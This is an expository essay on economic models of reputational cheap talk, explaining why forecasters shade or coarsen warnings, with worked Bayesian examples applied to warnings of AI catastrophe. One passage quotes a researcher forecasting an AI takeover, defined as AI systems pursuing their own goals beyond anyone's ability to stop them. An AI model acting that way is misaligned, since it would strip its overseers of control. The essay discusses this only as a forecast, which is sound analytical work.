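# Why forecasters who care about their reputation may choose to be vague: the formal models and their application to AI catastrophe warnings

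## What makes a forecast vague, and how a forecaster's reputation is formed

Reputational cheap talk is the economists' term for forecasts and advice from experts whose only reward is to seem well informed. Since the 1980s, economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of such experts, including stock analysts, company managers and politicians. A reputation for accuracy can be very valuable. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013) note in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* that Alan Greenspan spent most of his career running a firm that sold economic forecasts before he joined the Federal Reserve. In some of the models, experts who want to look accurate say less than they know, and in others they lean towards bold claims. Warnings that artificial intelligence may cause a catastrophe raise the same issue, because some of them give no date or probability. Whether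 the models apply to a warning depends first on what kind of imprecision it has.

### One warning in four wordings

Suppose an expert fears a disaster caused by AI. The expert could word the fear in any of these ways:

- Coarse: "The risk of an AI catastrophe is high."
- Hedged: "AI could cause a catastrophe."
- Undated: "AI will eventually cause a catastrophe."
- Precise: "There is a 20% chance that by the end of 2035 an accident or attack involving AI will kill at least a million people."

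A message is coarse if the expert would send it after many different pieces of evidence, so that it conveys less than the expert knows. An example is answering "high" whether the evidence points to 20%, 50% or 90%. Numbers can be coarse too, as when an expert can tell a 60% risk from a 90% risk but says "75%" for both. One way to measure coarseness is to count how many parts a vocabulary divides the scale from 0 to 100% into. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, count two for phrases such as "we assess", three for low, moderate and high confidence, seven for the probability words that US intelligence guidelines recommend, and 101 for whole percentages.

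A hedged forecast has a qualifier, a range, a condition or an imprecise probability word that weakens it. "Could" is compatible with any probability above zero. Sherman Kent pointed out to his fellow intelligence analysts, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, that "the Soviets could develop a radar" may also mean only that they have the ability. On that reading, "AI could cause a catastrophe" is hardly a forecast. Stronger qualifiers do not always help. In 1951 Kent and his colleagues on the board that oversaw the drafting of US intelligence estimates agreed to call a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". He later found that the members had meant anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

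An undated forecast can come true, but listeners can never count it as wrong because it sets no deadline. Kent's example comes from a briefing on a foreign airfield, about whether the owners would lengthen the runways: "sooner or later they probably will". The word "probably" also hedges the forecast.

The precise version names an event, a deadline and a probability, but the audience can learn little from a single outcome about whether 20% was the right number. A listener might hear a rival put the same risk at 5% and think the two figures equally likely to be right. If 2035 ends without the disaster, the listener's confidence in the 20% figure should fall only from 50% to about 46%, because both experts thought that outcome likely. If the disaster happens, it should rise to 80%. Friedman and colleagues therefore judge many forecasts together. With many forecasts of 70%, one can check whether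 about 70% of them came true.

Real warnings mix these properties. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a lecture in Toronto by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he then defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and making the decisions that humans make today, with nobody able to stop them. The forecast therefore had a defined event and a deadline, but "high risk" gave only a coarse probability. Christiano then put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. That is close to a number, but it is conditional, so nobody will be able to score it if governments slow development. A week later, in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he spoke of "more like a 10% risk than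 a 1% risk over the next year". This wording indicates the order of magnitude but leaves open whether he meant 7% or 15%.

### Signals, messages and cheap talk

In these models, the *state* is the fact at issue, here whether the disaster happens by 2035. The *prior* is the probability everyone assigns to the disaster before the expert speaks. The expert receives a *signal*, which is private information about the state, such as an unpublished test result or a judgement based on long experience. The *message* is what the expert tells the audience, and it need not match the signal. If the audience later learns the state, it compares the state with the message and revises its opinion of the expert. *Reputation* is the probability the audience assigns to the expert being skilled, meaning that the expert receives good signals. *Validation* is whatever the audience can check afterwards. *Reputational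 cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) sets out the model in this form, and most later work builds on it.

Talk is *cheap* when sending a message does not in itself make the speaker better or worse off, and the speaker cannot prove the message at the time. Such talk can still be useful. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer, who does not and must give her either a demanding job or an easy one. Suppose Sally would enjoy the demanding job if she were able and be miserable in it if she were less able. Then the employer can believe what she says about her ability, because she has no reason to lie.

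This pattern is an *equilibrium* because each message is the best one for the person who sends it, given how the listener will interpret it, and the listener interprets the messages correctly, given who sends them. It is also an example of *separation*, because able and less able people here send different messages and so reveal their ability. If the demanding job paid better, so that Sally wanted it whatever her ability, both kinds of Sally would claim to be able, and the claim would carry no information. If Sally instead wants to exaggerate only a little, rough statements can be believable where exact ones are not, because the only false statements available would exaggerate more than she wants. Every such game also has a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the listener ignores everything the speaker says and the speaker, knowing this, talks at random.

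An expert who wants a good reputation is in the same position as Sally when she wants the better-paid job. Skilled and unskilled experts alike want the audience to think they are skilled, so the audience learns nothing when an expert claims to be well informed. Communication is still possible because of validation. Ottaviani and Sørensen stress that their audience, unlike Sally's employer, has a second source of information, because it sees the state of the world before it judges the expert.

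### Career concerns

*Career concerns* is the term for the idea that people act now with an eye to what others will conclude about their ability. The economist Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that managers' concern for their reputation in the labour market would often be enough to make them work properly, and Bengt Holmström turned this into a formal model. In Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems*, which circulated from 1982, a manager's output in each period is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and employers see only the total. Employers pay in advance, so the manager would have no reason to work if there were only one period. With more periods, the manager works because good output today makes employers think better of the manager's talent and raises tomorrow's wage.

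Employers know how much effort to expect and subtract it before they judge talent, so the manager's effort doesn't mislead them. The manager still has to work that hard, because anyone who works less than employers expect will look less talented than they are. This incentive is strongest early in a career, when employers know little and each new result changes their opinion a lot. If talent never changes, effort falls toward zero as the record grows.

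The same logic applies to forecasting, except that a forecaster who wants to look talented can choose what to say as well as how hard to work.

### A worked example

In this example, half of all experts are skilled and half are unskilled, and nobody, including the experts themselves, knows which are which. A skilled expert's signal is right 80% of the time and an unskilled expert's 60%. These numbers fit the simplest case in Ottaviani and Sørensen, in which every signal is either the truth or the toss of a fair coin. Skilled experts receive the truth 60% of the time and a coin toss the other 40%. Half of those tosses are right, which brings the total to 80%. Unskilled experts receive the truth 20% of the time and a coin toss the other 80%, which brings their total to 60%.

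Suppose that experts report their signals honestly and that the audience later sees the state. Take 100 experts. Of the 50 skilled ones, 40 turn out right and 10 wrong; of the 50 unskilled ones, 30 turn out right and 20 wrong. So 70 experts made a correct report, and 40 of those are skilled. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is the same sum in general form:

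P(skilled | correct) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 0.57

P(skilled | wrong) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.10 / 0.30 ≈ 0.33

An expert's reputation starts at 0.50, rises to 0.57 after a correct report and falls to 0.33 after a wrong one. The fall is more than twice the rise because both kinds of expert are usually right, so an error gives more information about which kind the expert is. After one mistake, an expert needs three correct reports to get back above 0.50.

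The larger possible loss is not a reason for an expert to avoid the test, because it is also less likely than the gain. Experts are right 70% of the time, so their expected reputation after the test is 0.7 × 0.57 + 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.50, the same as before. This holds for any numbers, because Bayesian reputation is a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. *Reputation without a Control Group* (2026) applies the point to advisers, who cannot expect agreeing to an evaluation to raise or lower their standing.

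Whether the expert minds the test then depends on how rewards change with reputation. Holmström had already shown this for managers who choose investments, whose success or failure corresponds to a forecast being right or wrong. If pay rises linearly with reputation and the manager does not mind risk, he has no preference among projects or between investing and not investing. A manager who dislikes risk will prefer not to invest, and will report that nothing was worth investing in. Holmström added that this aversion to investing weakens if rewards rise steeply for managers with the highest reputations.

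All of these calculations assume honest reporting. Ottaviani and Sørensen's main result is that experts who care about their reputation will usually not report everything honestly, which needs a separate argument.

### What the word "strategic" adds

Calling vagueness strategic means claiming that the expert could have told the audience more, and chose the wording because it serves the expert's reputation. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, made this claim about well-known pundits in *Edge Master Class 2015*. He argued that they describe vivid scenarios but leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, so that nobody can assess their accuracy, and that a rational pundit would do this in a world full of surprises. The choice need not be conscious. Kent thought that analysts "consciously or subconsciously" look for expressions that seem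 to have a definite meaning but free the writer from responsibility.

Vague wording alone does not show that a forecaster is protecting a reputation. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, as Friedman and colleagues recount, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The message was coarse, since they had a figure and withheld it. But the officer who drafted it later said he had expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good". If so, the vagueness was a failure to communicate and did not protect anyone's reputation.

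An expert may also be vague because their knowledge is vague. Kent disliked evasive prose, but he wanted analysts to write just "possible" when they could not honestly give odds, for instance about a decision that a foreign government had not yet made. Others go further and say that in any field as complex as world politics, numbers make gut feeling look more rigorous than it is.

Friedman and colleagues tested that view on 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world events. They rounded each numerical forecast to the middle of the range that a vaguer vocabulary would have put it in, then measured the loss of accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. The average error grew by only about 2% with seven equal ranges, about 12% with three, and 31% with two. For the best forecasters, rounding to two ranges increased the average error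 more than sixfold. This suggests that people often know more than words like "likely" convey, and that the most skilled forecasters withhold the most information when they are vague.

That finding weakens the defence that forecasters are vague because they have no more precise estimate, at least for questions like the tournament's, which had clear answers and which forecasters typically faced about eleven weeks before the close. It weakens that defence much less for a question about 2035 or later, where an expert who says only "high" may have no more precise estimate to give. To tell honest vagueness from strategic vagueness, one has to check whether the same expert gives more precise figures in private or changes the wording when the rewards change, because the two can't be distinguished from the forecast's wording alone.

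## Why experts judged on accuracy do not report all they know

Honest reporting can lower an expert's expected reputation even when the audience will learn the truth and apply Bayes' rule correctly. This happens when the expert's evidence points to something everyone else thinks is unlikely.

As in the worked example, half the experts are skilled (right 80% of the time) and half are unskilled (right 60% of the time). Each expert now receives a "yes" or "no" signal about whether an AI catastrophe will happen by 2035. Everyone starts from a prior of 10%, and the audience will see the outcome.

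### A "yes" signal at a 10% prior

An expert who does not know their own skill should treat the signal as 70% reliable. Of 1,000 situations like this one, 100 would end in catastrophe, and 70 of those would produce a "yes" signal. The other 900 would produce 270 false "yes" signals. An expert with a "yes" signal should therefore put the risk at 70 out of 340, or about 21%. That is roughly double the 10% estimate before the signal, but a catastrophe is still unlikely.

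Suppose that the audience expects honest reports. As before, a correct report raises the expert's reputation from 0.50 to 0.57 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.33. The expert with a "yes" signal can then expect:

Say "yes": 0.21 × 0.57 + 0.79 × 0.33 ≈ 0.38

Say "no": 0.21 × 0.33 + 0.79 × 0.57 ≈ 0.52

So the expert does better by saying "no", despite believing that the risk is twice what the public thinks. The expert's own probability of being skilled should also be 0.38, because unskilled experts receive more false alarms, which makes a surprising signal evidence of poor information. An honest "yes" would reveal that evidence to the audience, so the expert conceals it by saying "no".

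The audience will realise that experts say "no" whatever their signal, so it will learn nothing from the word and leave every reputation at 0.50. Partial honesty fails too, because if only some of the experts with "yes" signals said "yes", the word would still reveal the signal and be worth 0.38, while "no" would be worth at least 0.50. Listeners are worse off because their estimate of the risk stays at 10%, whereas honest reports would have moved it up to 21% or down to about 5%.

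The prior causes the problem. Being right is worth 0.57 and being wrong 0.33 whichever word the expert uses, so the expert will name whichever outcome is more likely given the signal. If q is the prior probability of a catastrophe, an expert with a "yes" signal will report it only if

0.7q ≥ 0.3(1 − q), which means q ≥ 0.3.

The same calculation for a "no" signal gives q ≤ 0.7, so experts can report honestly at any prior from 30% to 70%. Ottaviani and Sørensen give a general rule. They define an expert's ability, t, as the share of the expert's signals that reveal the truth, while the rest are coin tosses. If Et is the average ability, honesty requires a prior between (1 − Et)/2 and (1 + Et)/2. Here t is 0.6 for skilled experts and 0.2 for unskilled ones, so Et is 0.4 and the limits are again 0.3 and 0.7.

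### Why small lies undermine honesty

Real evidence comes in many strengths, and this makes honesty much harder to sustain. In the general model, an expert with signal s sends message m before anyone observes the state x. The expert still does not know their own ability, and cannot affect the state or what the audience sees of it. The expert's payoff from message m when the state turns out to be x is

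W(m|x) = ∫ v(t) p(t|m,x) dt.

Here p(t|m,x) is the probability that the audience gives to each level of ability after hearing the message and seeing the outcome, and v(t) is what it is worth to the expert to have that ability in the audience's eyes. In the example, W is 0.57 for a correct report and 0.33 for a wrong one. When choosing the message, the expert does not yet know the state and must average over the possible outcomes, using the probabilities q(x|s) that the signal justifies:

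V(m|s) = ∫ W(m|x) q(x|s) dx.

The figures 0.38 and 0.52 are values of V. Truth-telling is an equilibrium if the honest message gives the highest V after every signal when the audience expects honesty.

With only two signals, this condition can hold with some margin. At a prior of 40%, an expert with a "yes" signal thinks a catastrophe more likely than not and could lie only by reporting a "no" signal. With a continuous range of signals, the expert could also report a signal slightly stronger or weaker than the real one. Experts will then be honest only if, whatever their signal, they gain nothing by slightly overstating or understating it.

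Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that this balance almost never holds. Even if a particular prior and reward function v(t) produce it, some arbitrarily small change to them will break it. The only general exception is a signal that reveals nothing about the expert's ability, in which case the expert has no reputation at stake.

They also describe two special cases in which the expert reports honestly. In one, the expert receives a signal on a continuous scale that is either exactly true or pure noise, so any claim other than that signal has no chance of being exactly right. In the other, nobody has prior information and all states are equally likely. A forecast about a much-discussed risk resembles neither case, because the public already has an opinion and the experts' evidence is imperfect but not worthless.

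### Direction without intensity

To find out how much information does get through, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Professional advice*, use a specific kind of continuous signal. Signals run from −1 to 1, and the probability density of signal s, given state x and ability t, is

f(s|x,t) = (1 + stx)/2.

States can also lie anywhere from −1 to 1, but the simplest version has only two, which can stand for catastrophe (x = 1) and no catastrophe (x = −1). The sign of s gives the direction of the evidence, and the absolute value of s gives its intensity, so a signal of 0 carries no information. With probability t the signal comes from a source that tends to indicate the true state, and otherwise it is noise. If expected ability is 0.5 and the prior probability of catastrophe is 50%, a signal of 0.6 justifies raising that probability to 65%, and a signal of 1, the strongest possible, justifies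 75%.

In this model the expert's payoff simplifies to

W(m|x) = mx/(1 + mxEt),

where m now stands for the average signal that the audience infers from the message, and a payoff of zero means that the expert's reputation does not change. Consider an expert with a signal of 0.6 and an audience that expects honesty. An honest report earns 0.46 if the catastrophe happens and −0.86 if it does not. At probabilities of 65% and 35%, the expected payoff is zero. Claiming a signal of only 0.3 earns 0.26 or −0.35, which gives an expected payoff of about 0.05. The expert therefore gains by claiming about half the real strength of the evidence.

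A strong claim that turns out wrong damages an expert's reputation more than a moderate one does. Able experts rarely receive a strong signal that points the wrong way, so the audience will suspect that the signal was noise. This pulls experts' reports towards the middle. If the public already leans far enough to one side, every expert is pulled towards that side instead. When the public's prior probability of catastrophe is 10%, for example, every expert would like to report a signal less alarming than the real one.

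These temptations limit how many messages an audience can believe. Suppose that, at a prior of 50%, experts try to use three phrases: "unlikely" for negative signals, "likely" for signals from 0 to 0.5 and "very likely" for signals above 0.5. The audience then reads "likely" as an average signal of 0.25 and "very likely" as one of 0.75. An expert with a signal just above 0.5 can expect about 0.03 from "likely" and −0.11 from "very likely", and so chooses the weaker phrase. Only experts with signals above about 0.96 prefer "very likely". Once the audience understands this, it reads "very likely" as a claim to nearly the strongest possible signal. The phrase is then so risky that even an expert with a signal of 1 prefers "likely", and experts stop using "very likely".

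Ottaviani and Sørensen show that any attempt to use more than two messages fails in this model. Two messages that favor the same outcome can't both stay in use, because experts on the border between them always prefer the safer one. Messages that favor opposite outcomes can, because experts with different evidence disagree about which will turn out right. At a prior of 50%, experts with positive signals say "likely" and the rest say "unlikely". "Likely" raises the audience's estimate to 62.5% whether the expert privately believes 51% or 75%, so the audience learns the direction of the evidence but not its strength.

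### When no message is credible

An expert can credibly convey even the direction of their evidence only if the public considers the two outcomes almost equally likely. Ottaviani and Sørensen calculate that, for an expert with an expected ability of 0.5, informative talk requires a prior between about 0.493 and 0.507. A better reputation widens this range, but never beyond one third to two thirds. If the public put the probability of a catastrophe at 10%, no expert of this kind could say anything credible about it.

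This range is much narrower than the 30% to 70% of the two-signal example because many experts now have weak evidence. Suppose the prior is 55%. An expert whose signal is 0 puts the probability at 55% and will say "likely", and so will some experts whose signals are slightly negative. This makes "likely" a weaker and safer claim, while saying "unlikely" now implies strong contrary evidence. More experts therefore switch to "likely", until all of them say it and the word carries no information.

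Inside the narrow range, an equilibrium can exist only if experts set a higher bar for the message that the public already favours. At a prior of 50.5%, there is one equilibrium in which experts say "likely" only if their signal is at least 0.329, which corresponds to a private estimate of about 59%. An expert whose estimate is 58% therefore says "unlikely", which lowers the audience's estimate to 42%. The audience is right to respond this way, because most experts who say "unlikely" have much lower estimates and the audience cannot tell them apart.

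The same arithmetic explains a kind of herding. If the prior is 50% and the first expert says "likely", the public estimate rises to 62.5%. This new prior is outside the range, so a second expert with the same expected ability can only repeat the first expert's view, whatever their own evidence. Ten experts who speak in turn and agree may therefore provide no more information than the first one alone.

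If rewards rise linearly with reputation, experts gain nothing on average from shading their reports, because their expected future reputation equals their current one however much they reveal. Each expert still has a reason to shade a report after seeing the evidence, and a rational audience allows for this. As a result, decision-makers receive worse advice, and future employers learn less about which experts are able.

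### Coarse information can come in exact numbers

The theory predicts that experts with different evidence will send the same message, but it does not predict how they will phrase it, because words in a cheap-talk model mean whatever the audience has learned to infer from them. The results therefore do not explain why experts use vague words. The experts who say "likely" at a 50% prior could equally well say "high", "a serious risk" or "62.5%". The number would accurately state what the audience should believe after hearing it, but it would be just as coarse as the word.

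An expert who used ten vague phrases for ten strengths of evidence would convey more than the single number does, if the audience knew the code. Detecting coarseness therefore requires comparing the variety of an expert's messages with the variety of the evidence behind them. In *Professional Advice*, an earlier version of the 2006 paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002) point out that if many similar experts answered at the same time, their forecasts should cluster on at most two positions.

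A vague warning such as "AI could cause a catastrophe" is therefore not in itself evidence for this theory. Precise forecasts can also fit it well, as when a group of experts all say "there is a 20% chance by the end of 2035" although some privately believe 12% and others 40%. Explaining why an expert would prefer "could" to a number requires a further reason, such as wanting to avoid having the forecast checked or to influence what people do.

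### Shaded forecasts and coarse forecasts

Experts' behavior also depends on whether the audience understands their incentives. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, compare the two kinds of audience in a model where the state and the signals are normally distributed. Suppose the public expects economic growth of 2%, and each forecaster has a private signal exactly as reliable as that expectation. An honest forecaster gives the two equal weight, so a forecaster with a signal of 4% forecasts 3%.

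A naive audience assumes that forecasts are honest. When it hears a forecast of 3%, it infers that the forecaster's signal was 4%, and it later judges the forecaster by how close the inferred signal came to actual growth. The forecaster expects growth of 3%, so wants the audience to believe the signal was 3%. An honest forecaster with a 3% signal would say 2.5%, so this forecaster says 2.5%, which is closer to the prior than the honest forecast of 3%.

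A rational audience would correct for the shading, which gives the forecaster a reason to shade further. No equilibrium can therefore let the audience work out the exact signal, but one can exist in which forecasters reveal only whether their signal was above or below 2%. If the prior and the signal's error each have a standard deviation of one percentage point, and forecasters state the growth rate that the audience should expect given this information, every forecast is either 2.56% or 1.44%.

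| Private signal | Honest forecast | Forecast to a naive audience | Forecast to a rational audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 1.50% | 1.44% |
| 1% | 1.50% | 1.75% | 1.44% |
| 3% | 2.50% | 2.25% | 2.56% |
| 4% | 3.00% | 2.50% | 2.56% |

The forecasts in the last column are unbiased but imprecise. Some forecasters who say 2.56% privately expect more and others less, but growth averages 2.56% when they give that forecast. The forecasts in the third column are biased, since growth averages 3% when forecasters say 2.5%.

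A direct test of the theory would use the regression

x = α₀ + α₁m + α₂y + α₃s + ε,

where x is the outcome, m the forecast, y any public information, s the forecaster's private signal and ε the error. If the audience is rational, the forecast should be right on average, so that α₀ is 0 and α₁ is 1 when the researcher leaves out y and s. Public information should add nothing, so α₂ should be 0. The private signal should still help to predict the outcome, so α₃ should be positive. In the table, forecasters with signals of 3% and 4% both say 2.56%, but growth will average 2.5% in the first case and 3% in the second.

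Ottaviani and Sørensen name three obstacles to this test. Researchers usually cannot observe what the audience came to believe, so they have to use the forecasts instead. They must then assume that forecasters state the belief that their message justifies, because in theory the wording could be anything. Finally, researchers rarely see the private signals, which they need to estimate α₃.

Most researchers have therefore used a simpler test, checking whether forecasts are correlated with their own errors. Shaded forecasts should show a negative correlation. Honest and coarse forecasts should both show none, so the test cannot tell them apart. Most studies have found a positive correlation, which means that forecasters exaggerate. Some economists doubted that the early results were statistically significant, but Ottaviani and Sørensen accept that later work on stock analysts' earnings forecasts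 clearly shows exaggeration. They acknowledge that this fits neither version of their reputational model but does fit a contest in which the most accurate forecaster wins the prize.

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, ran a laboratory experiment, which let them control the private signals. They gave 94 participants the roles of reporter and evaluator. A computer drew a ball with a coloured shell, which only the reporter saw, and a hidden core, whose colour was the state. The core was more likely to be blue than orange. In half of the draws the shell always matched the core, and in the other half it was uninformative. Evaluators saw the report and the core, then estimated the probability that the shell had been informative. Reporters earned more the higher this estimate was. Those who saw an orange shell could report it truthfully or claim to have seen a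 blue one. In this setup, truth-telling can be an equilibrium as long as the prior probability of blue is no higher than 75%.

Reporters chose the truthful plan 49% of the time at a prior of 60% and 37% of the time at 80%, and the theory predicts a drop. But many reporters hid surprising evidence even at 60%, where honesty can be an equilibrium, and many told the truth at 80%, where it cannot. About 30% of reporters were truthful at both priors, 41% mostly misreported at both, and only 15% switched as the theory predicts. Evaluators were also poor at learning what reporters were doing. At the 80% prior, they put more weight on whether a report was accurate, although reporters misreported more often there, which made accuracy less informative. The experiment supports the claim that a lopsided prior discourages honesty, but it gives little support to the assumption that audiences correct for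 this.

### How far the results extend

The two-message limit holds less generally than the failure of full honesty. Ottaviani and Sørensen construct an example with three messages by changing the noise so that extreme signals come more often from uninformative sources, which makes a middling message more attractive. At a 50% prior and an expected ability of 0.5, experts can then credibly report whether their signal is below about −0.8, above about 0.8 or in between. Ottaviani and Sørensen could not rule out equilibria with more than two messages when signals are normally distributed.

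The result that no message is credible at a lopsided prior also depends on signals having limited strength, such as being able to move an expert from 50% to 75% at most. If signals are normally distributed, they can be strong enough to overturn any prior, and there is always an equilibrium in which forecasters reveal whether their signal is above or below the public expectation. Which model fits AI risk better therefore depends on how strong experts' evidence could be. If the best available evidence could only move a reasonable person from 10% to 20%, the model with limited signals is the closer match.

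Experts who also care about the accuracy of the advice are still not fully honest as long as reputation has any weight, although Ottaviani and Sørensen conjecture that their messages become more detailed as accuracy matters more. Wanting to look better than rivals makes no difference if the experts' signals are independent given the state and each expert maximises an expected payoff that depends on everyone's true ability. But changing how the audience rewards experts can restore honesty. This happens if the audience commits in advance to judging forecasters only by the size of their errors. It also happens in Hörner and Onuchic's *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), where a judge has to choose between an expert and a quack.

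The 10% example depends most on the assumption that experts do not know how good they are. Experts with long records may well know. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that experts who know their own ability have a reason to exaggerate, because able people hold extreme views more often. They also find that, in their examples, there is then an equilibrium in which experts' reports convey some information, whatever the prior.

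Suppose the experts in the opening example know whether they are skilled. After a "yes" signal, a skilled expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 31% and an unskilled one at 14%. In the most informative equilibrium, every skilled expert with a "yes" signal says "yes", despite thinking a catastrophe unlikely, and unskilled experts with that signal say it about 63% of the time. Hearing "yes" now raises the audience's estimate from 10% to about 22%. An expert whose warning turns out to be wrong keeps a reputation of 0.44, compared with 0.33 when the audience expected everyone to report honestly. The reputation is higher because the audience knows that all skilled experts with a "yes" signal give the warning, but only some unskilled ones do.

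## When reputation rewards bold and precise claims

Experts who know they are skilled can risk warning of something the public thinks unlikely. Forecasters who don't know how skilled they are can also become bold if the audience rewards them differently. The clearest example is a contest that only the most accurate forecaster wins.

### Winner-take-all contests

The *Wall Street Journal* surveys economic forecasters twice a year and typically publishes a write-up of the one who came closest. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that people find it easier to remember who came first, though an observer with unlimited time would look at the size of everyone's errors. Forecasters therefore have a reason to care about their rank. In a contest, a rule fixed in advance awards the prize solely to whoever comes closest.

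Under that rule, forecasters gain most from being right when few others are. In the yes-or-no example, the experts' signals are right 70% of the time, and at a 10% prior they all say "no", even those whose "yes" signal has raised their own estimate to 21%. Suppose a large number of these experts enter a contest that splits a fixed prize equally among everyone who names the right outcome. If they all said "no", an expert with a "yes" signal could switch to "yes" and have a 21% chance of winning the whole prize, so at least one of them would switch.

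In equilibrium, a third of the experts with "yes" signals say "yes". If the catastrophe happens, 23% of the entrants will have been right, compared with 90% if it doesn't. A winning "yes" therefore earns a reward 3.9 times as large as a winning "no", which makes up for being 3.9 times less likely to win. The audience also learns from the forecasts, because only experts with "yes" signals say "yes".

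Ottaviani and Sørensen analyse the same incentive for numerical forecasts. A forecaster with signal s who forecasts c can expect a payoff of

U(c|s) = q(c|s) / γ(c|c).

The numerator is the probability density of outcome c given the forecaster's evidence. The denominator is the density of rivals who will also have forecast c if c turns out to be right. An honest forecast maximises the numerator, but the denominator is largest at the public expectation, because everyone gives that expectation some weight. A forecaster who moves slightly from the honest forecast, away from the public expectation, loses almost no accuracy and would share the prize with noticeably fewer rivals.

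In the growth example, the public expects 2%, a forecaster has an equally reliable private signal of 4%, and the honest forecast is 3%. A forecast of 4% is 37% as likely to be exactly right as a forecast of 3%, but if all the rivals are honest, only 22% as many of them would share the prize. The expected prize is therefore about 65% larger, and the best choice is 4%, which ignores the public expectation altogether. If the public expectation were more than about 1.6 times as precise as the private signal, a forecaster facing honest rivals would want to make the most extreme forecast possible.

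The rivals reason in the same way, though, and as they spread out there is less to gain from moving away from the centre. If τ is the precision of the private signals (one divided by the variance of their errors) and ν is the precision of the public expectation, forecasters in equilibrium give their own signal a weight of

C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν,

which is always more than the honest weight, τ/(τ + ν). With equal precisions C is 0.62, compared with an honest 0.50, so the forecaster with a 4% signal says 3.24%.

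Such a forecast is biased, but an audience that knows the rule can infer the signal of 4% from the forecast of 3.24%. The coarse reputational forecast of 2.56% would have hidden that signal. Marinovic and colleagues conclude that judging forecasters only against each other may reveal more information than judging them on absolute accuracy.

However, bold disagreement does not prove that a forecaster has private information. If the forecasters in a large contest have no private information, they choose different forecasts until the spread matches the public's uncertainty about the outcome. Some of their bold forecasts will then be right by luck.

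Real forecasters probably care about both prizes and reputation. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two in one model, where δ is the weight on reputation and 1 − δ the weight on winning. In the growth example, forecasters exaggerate when δ is below 20%, are honest at exactly 20%, and shift their forecasts towards the public expectation between 20% and 50%. Above 50%, they can no longer reveal their exact signals, and their forecasts become coarse. Different numbers would change these percentages but not the order.

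They then estimated the model on 1,318 forecasts of US economic growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. Forecasters gave their private information a weight of about 0.27, about twice the honest weight of 0.13. The estimated δ was below 1% and not statistically distinguishable from zero, which points to contest incentives.

I would not lean on that estimate too heavily.

 

Forecasters tend to make the same errors in the same year, so their forecasts are not independent, and the data cover only 33 years. Forecasters who overrate their own information would also produce the same pattern without any prize. Marinovic and colleagues also found that forecasts were even more dispersed in a survey that withholds forecasters' names than in *Business Week*. This weakens the idea that exaggeration comes from competing for publicity, although forecasters often seem to send the same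 numbers to both kinds of survey.

### Experts who know how good they are

Experts who know their own ability have a different reason to exaggerate. Suppose that in the growth example a skilled forecaster's private signal is three times as precise as the public expectation, and an unskilled forecaster's is a third as precise. If both are honest, the skilled forecaster gives the signal a weight of 75% and the unskilled one 25%. About 25% of skilled forecasters, but only 5% of unskilled ones, will then forecast growth above 3% or below 1%. If half of all forecasters are skilled, an audience that hears such a forecast should raise the probability that the forecaster is skilled from 50% to about 85%, before anyone knows what growth will be. Unskilled forecasters can therefore improve their reputations by claiming to be surer than they are.

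Brett Trueman noticed in 1994 that extreme predictions indicate precise information. Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole isolated the effect in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Oldtimers* (1996), a model of managers who know how precise their information is. The market sees managers' decisions but never learns the true state, so it infers their ability from the decisions alone. Managers respond by giving their private information too much weight.

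When the audience does learn the outcome, a bold forecaster risks being visibly wrong, which pulls forecasts back towards the public expectation. Whether forecasters still exaggerate depends partly on how firm that expectation is. If the public has little idea what will happen, skilled and unskilled forecasters both rely mainly on their own signals, so an extreme forecast reveals little about skill and forecasters are cautious. If the expectation is firm, only someone with very good information would have reason to depart from it, and Marinovic and colleagues find that forecasters exaggerate. A forecast about an event decades away is closer to Prendergast and Stole's case, since the audience has to judge the forecaster long before it knows the outcome.

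Theories differ on how boldness changes with age. Prendergast and Stole predict that managers who make repeated decisions about an unchanging state will be bold when young and cautious when old. Christopher Avery and Judith Chevalier argued in 1999 that young managers should be the cautious ones, because they don't yet know how good they are. The studies that Marinovic and colleagues review mostly support Avery and Chevalier's view. Owen Lamont, for example, found in 2002 that older and better-established economic forecasters made more extreme forecasts.

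Lamont also found that those forecasts were less accurate. By contrast, Michael Clement and Senyo Tse found that stock analysts' bold forecasts were more accurate than those that followed other analysts, and that analysts with good records were more likely to make them. Another study found that the boldest forecasters tended to have either the best or the worst past records. An audience that takes boldness as a sign of skill will therefore sometimes be right, but it will also reward forecasters with little reputation to lose.

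### An expert against a quack

Hörner and Onuchic reach a different result with a model in which the audience, a judge, has some knowledge of its own and must choose between two speakers. One speaker is an expert who knows the answer to a question, and the other is a quack who knows nothing about it. The speakers know which is which, but the judge does not. Both speak at the same time and want to be picked, and the judge must choose without first learning the answer.

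Suppose the answer is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the judge has a rough estimate that is always within 20 of the truth. The judge can rule out any claim more than 20 away from this estimate. Without the estimate, listening to the speakers would be no better than tossing a coin.

In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, the expert tells the truth and the quack picks a number at random from the whole range, so the quack's claims have the same distribution as true answers. The distributions have to match because if quacks avoided numbers near 100, for example, a claim near 100 would suggest expertise, the judge would favour it, and quacks would start making it.

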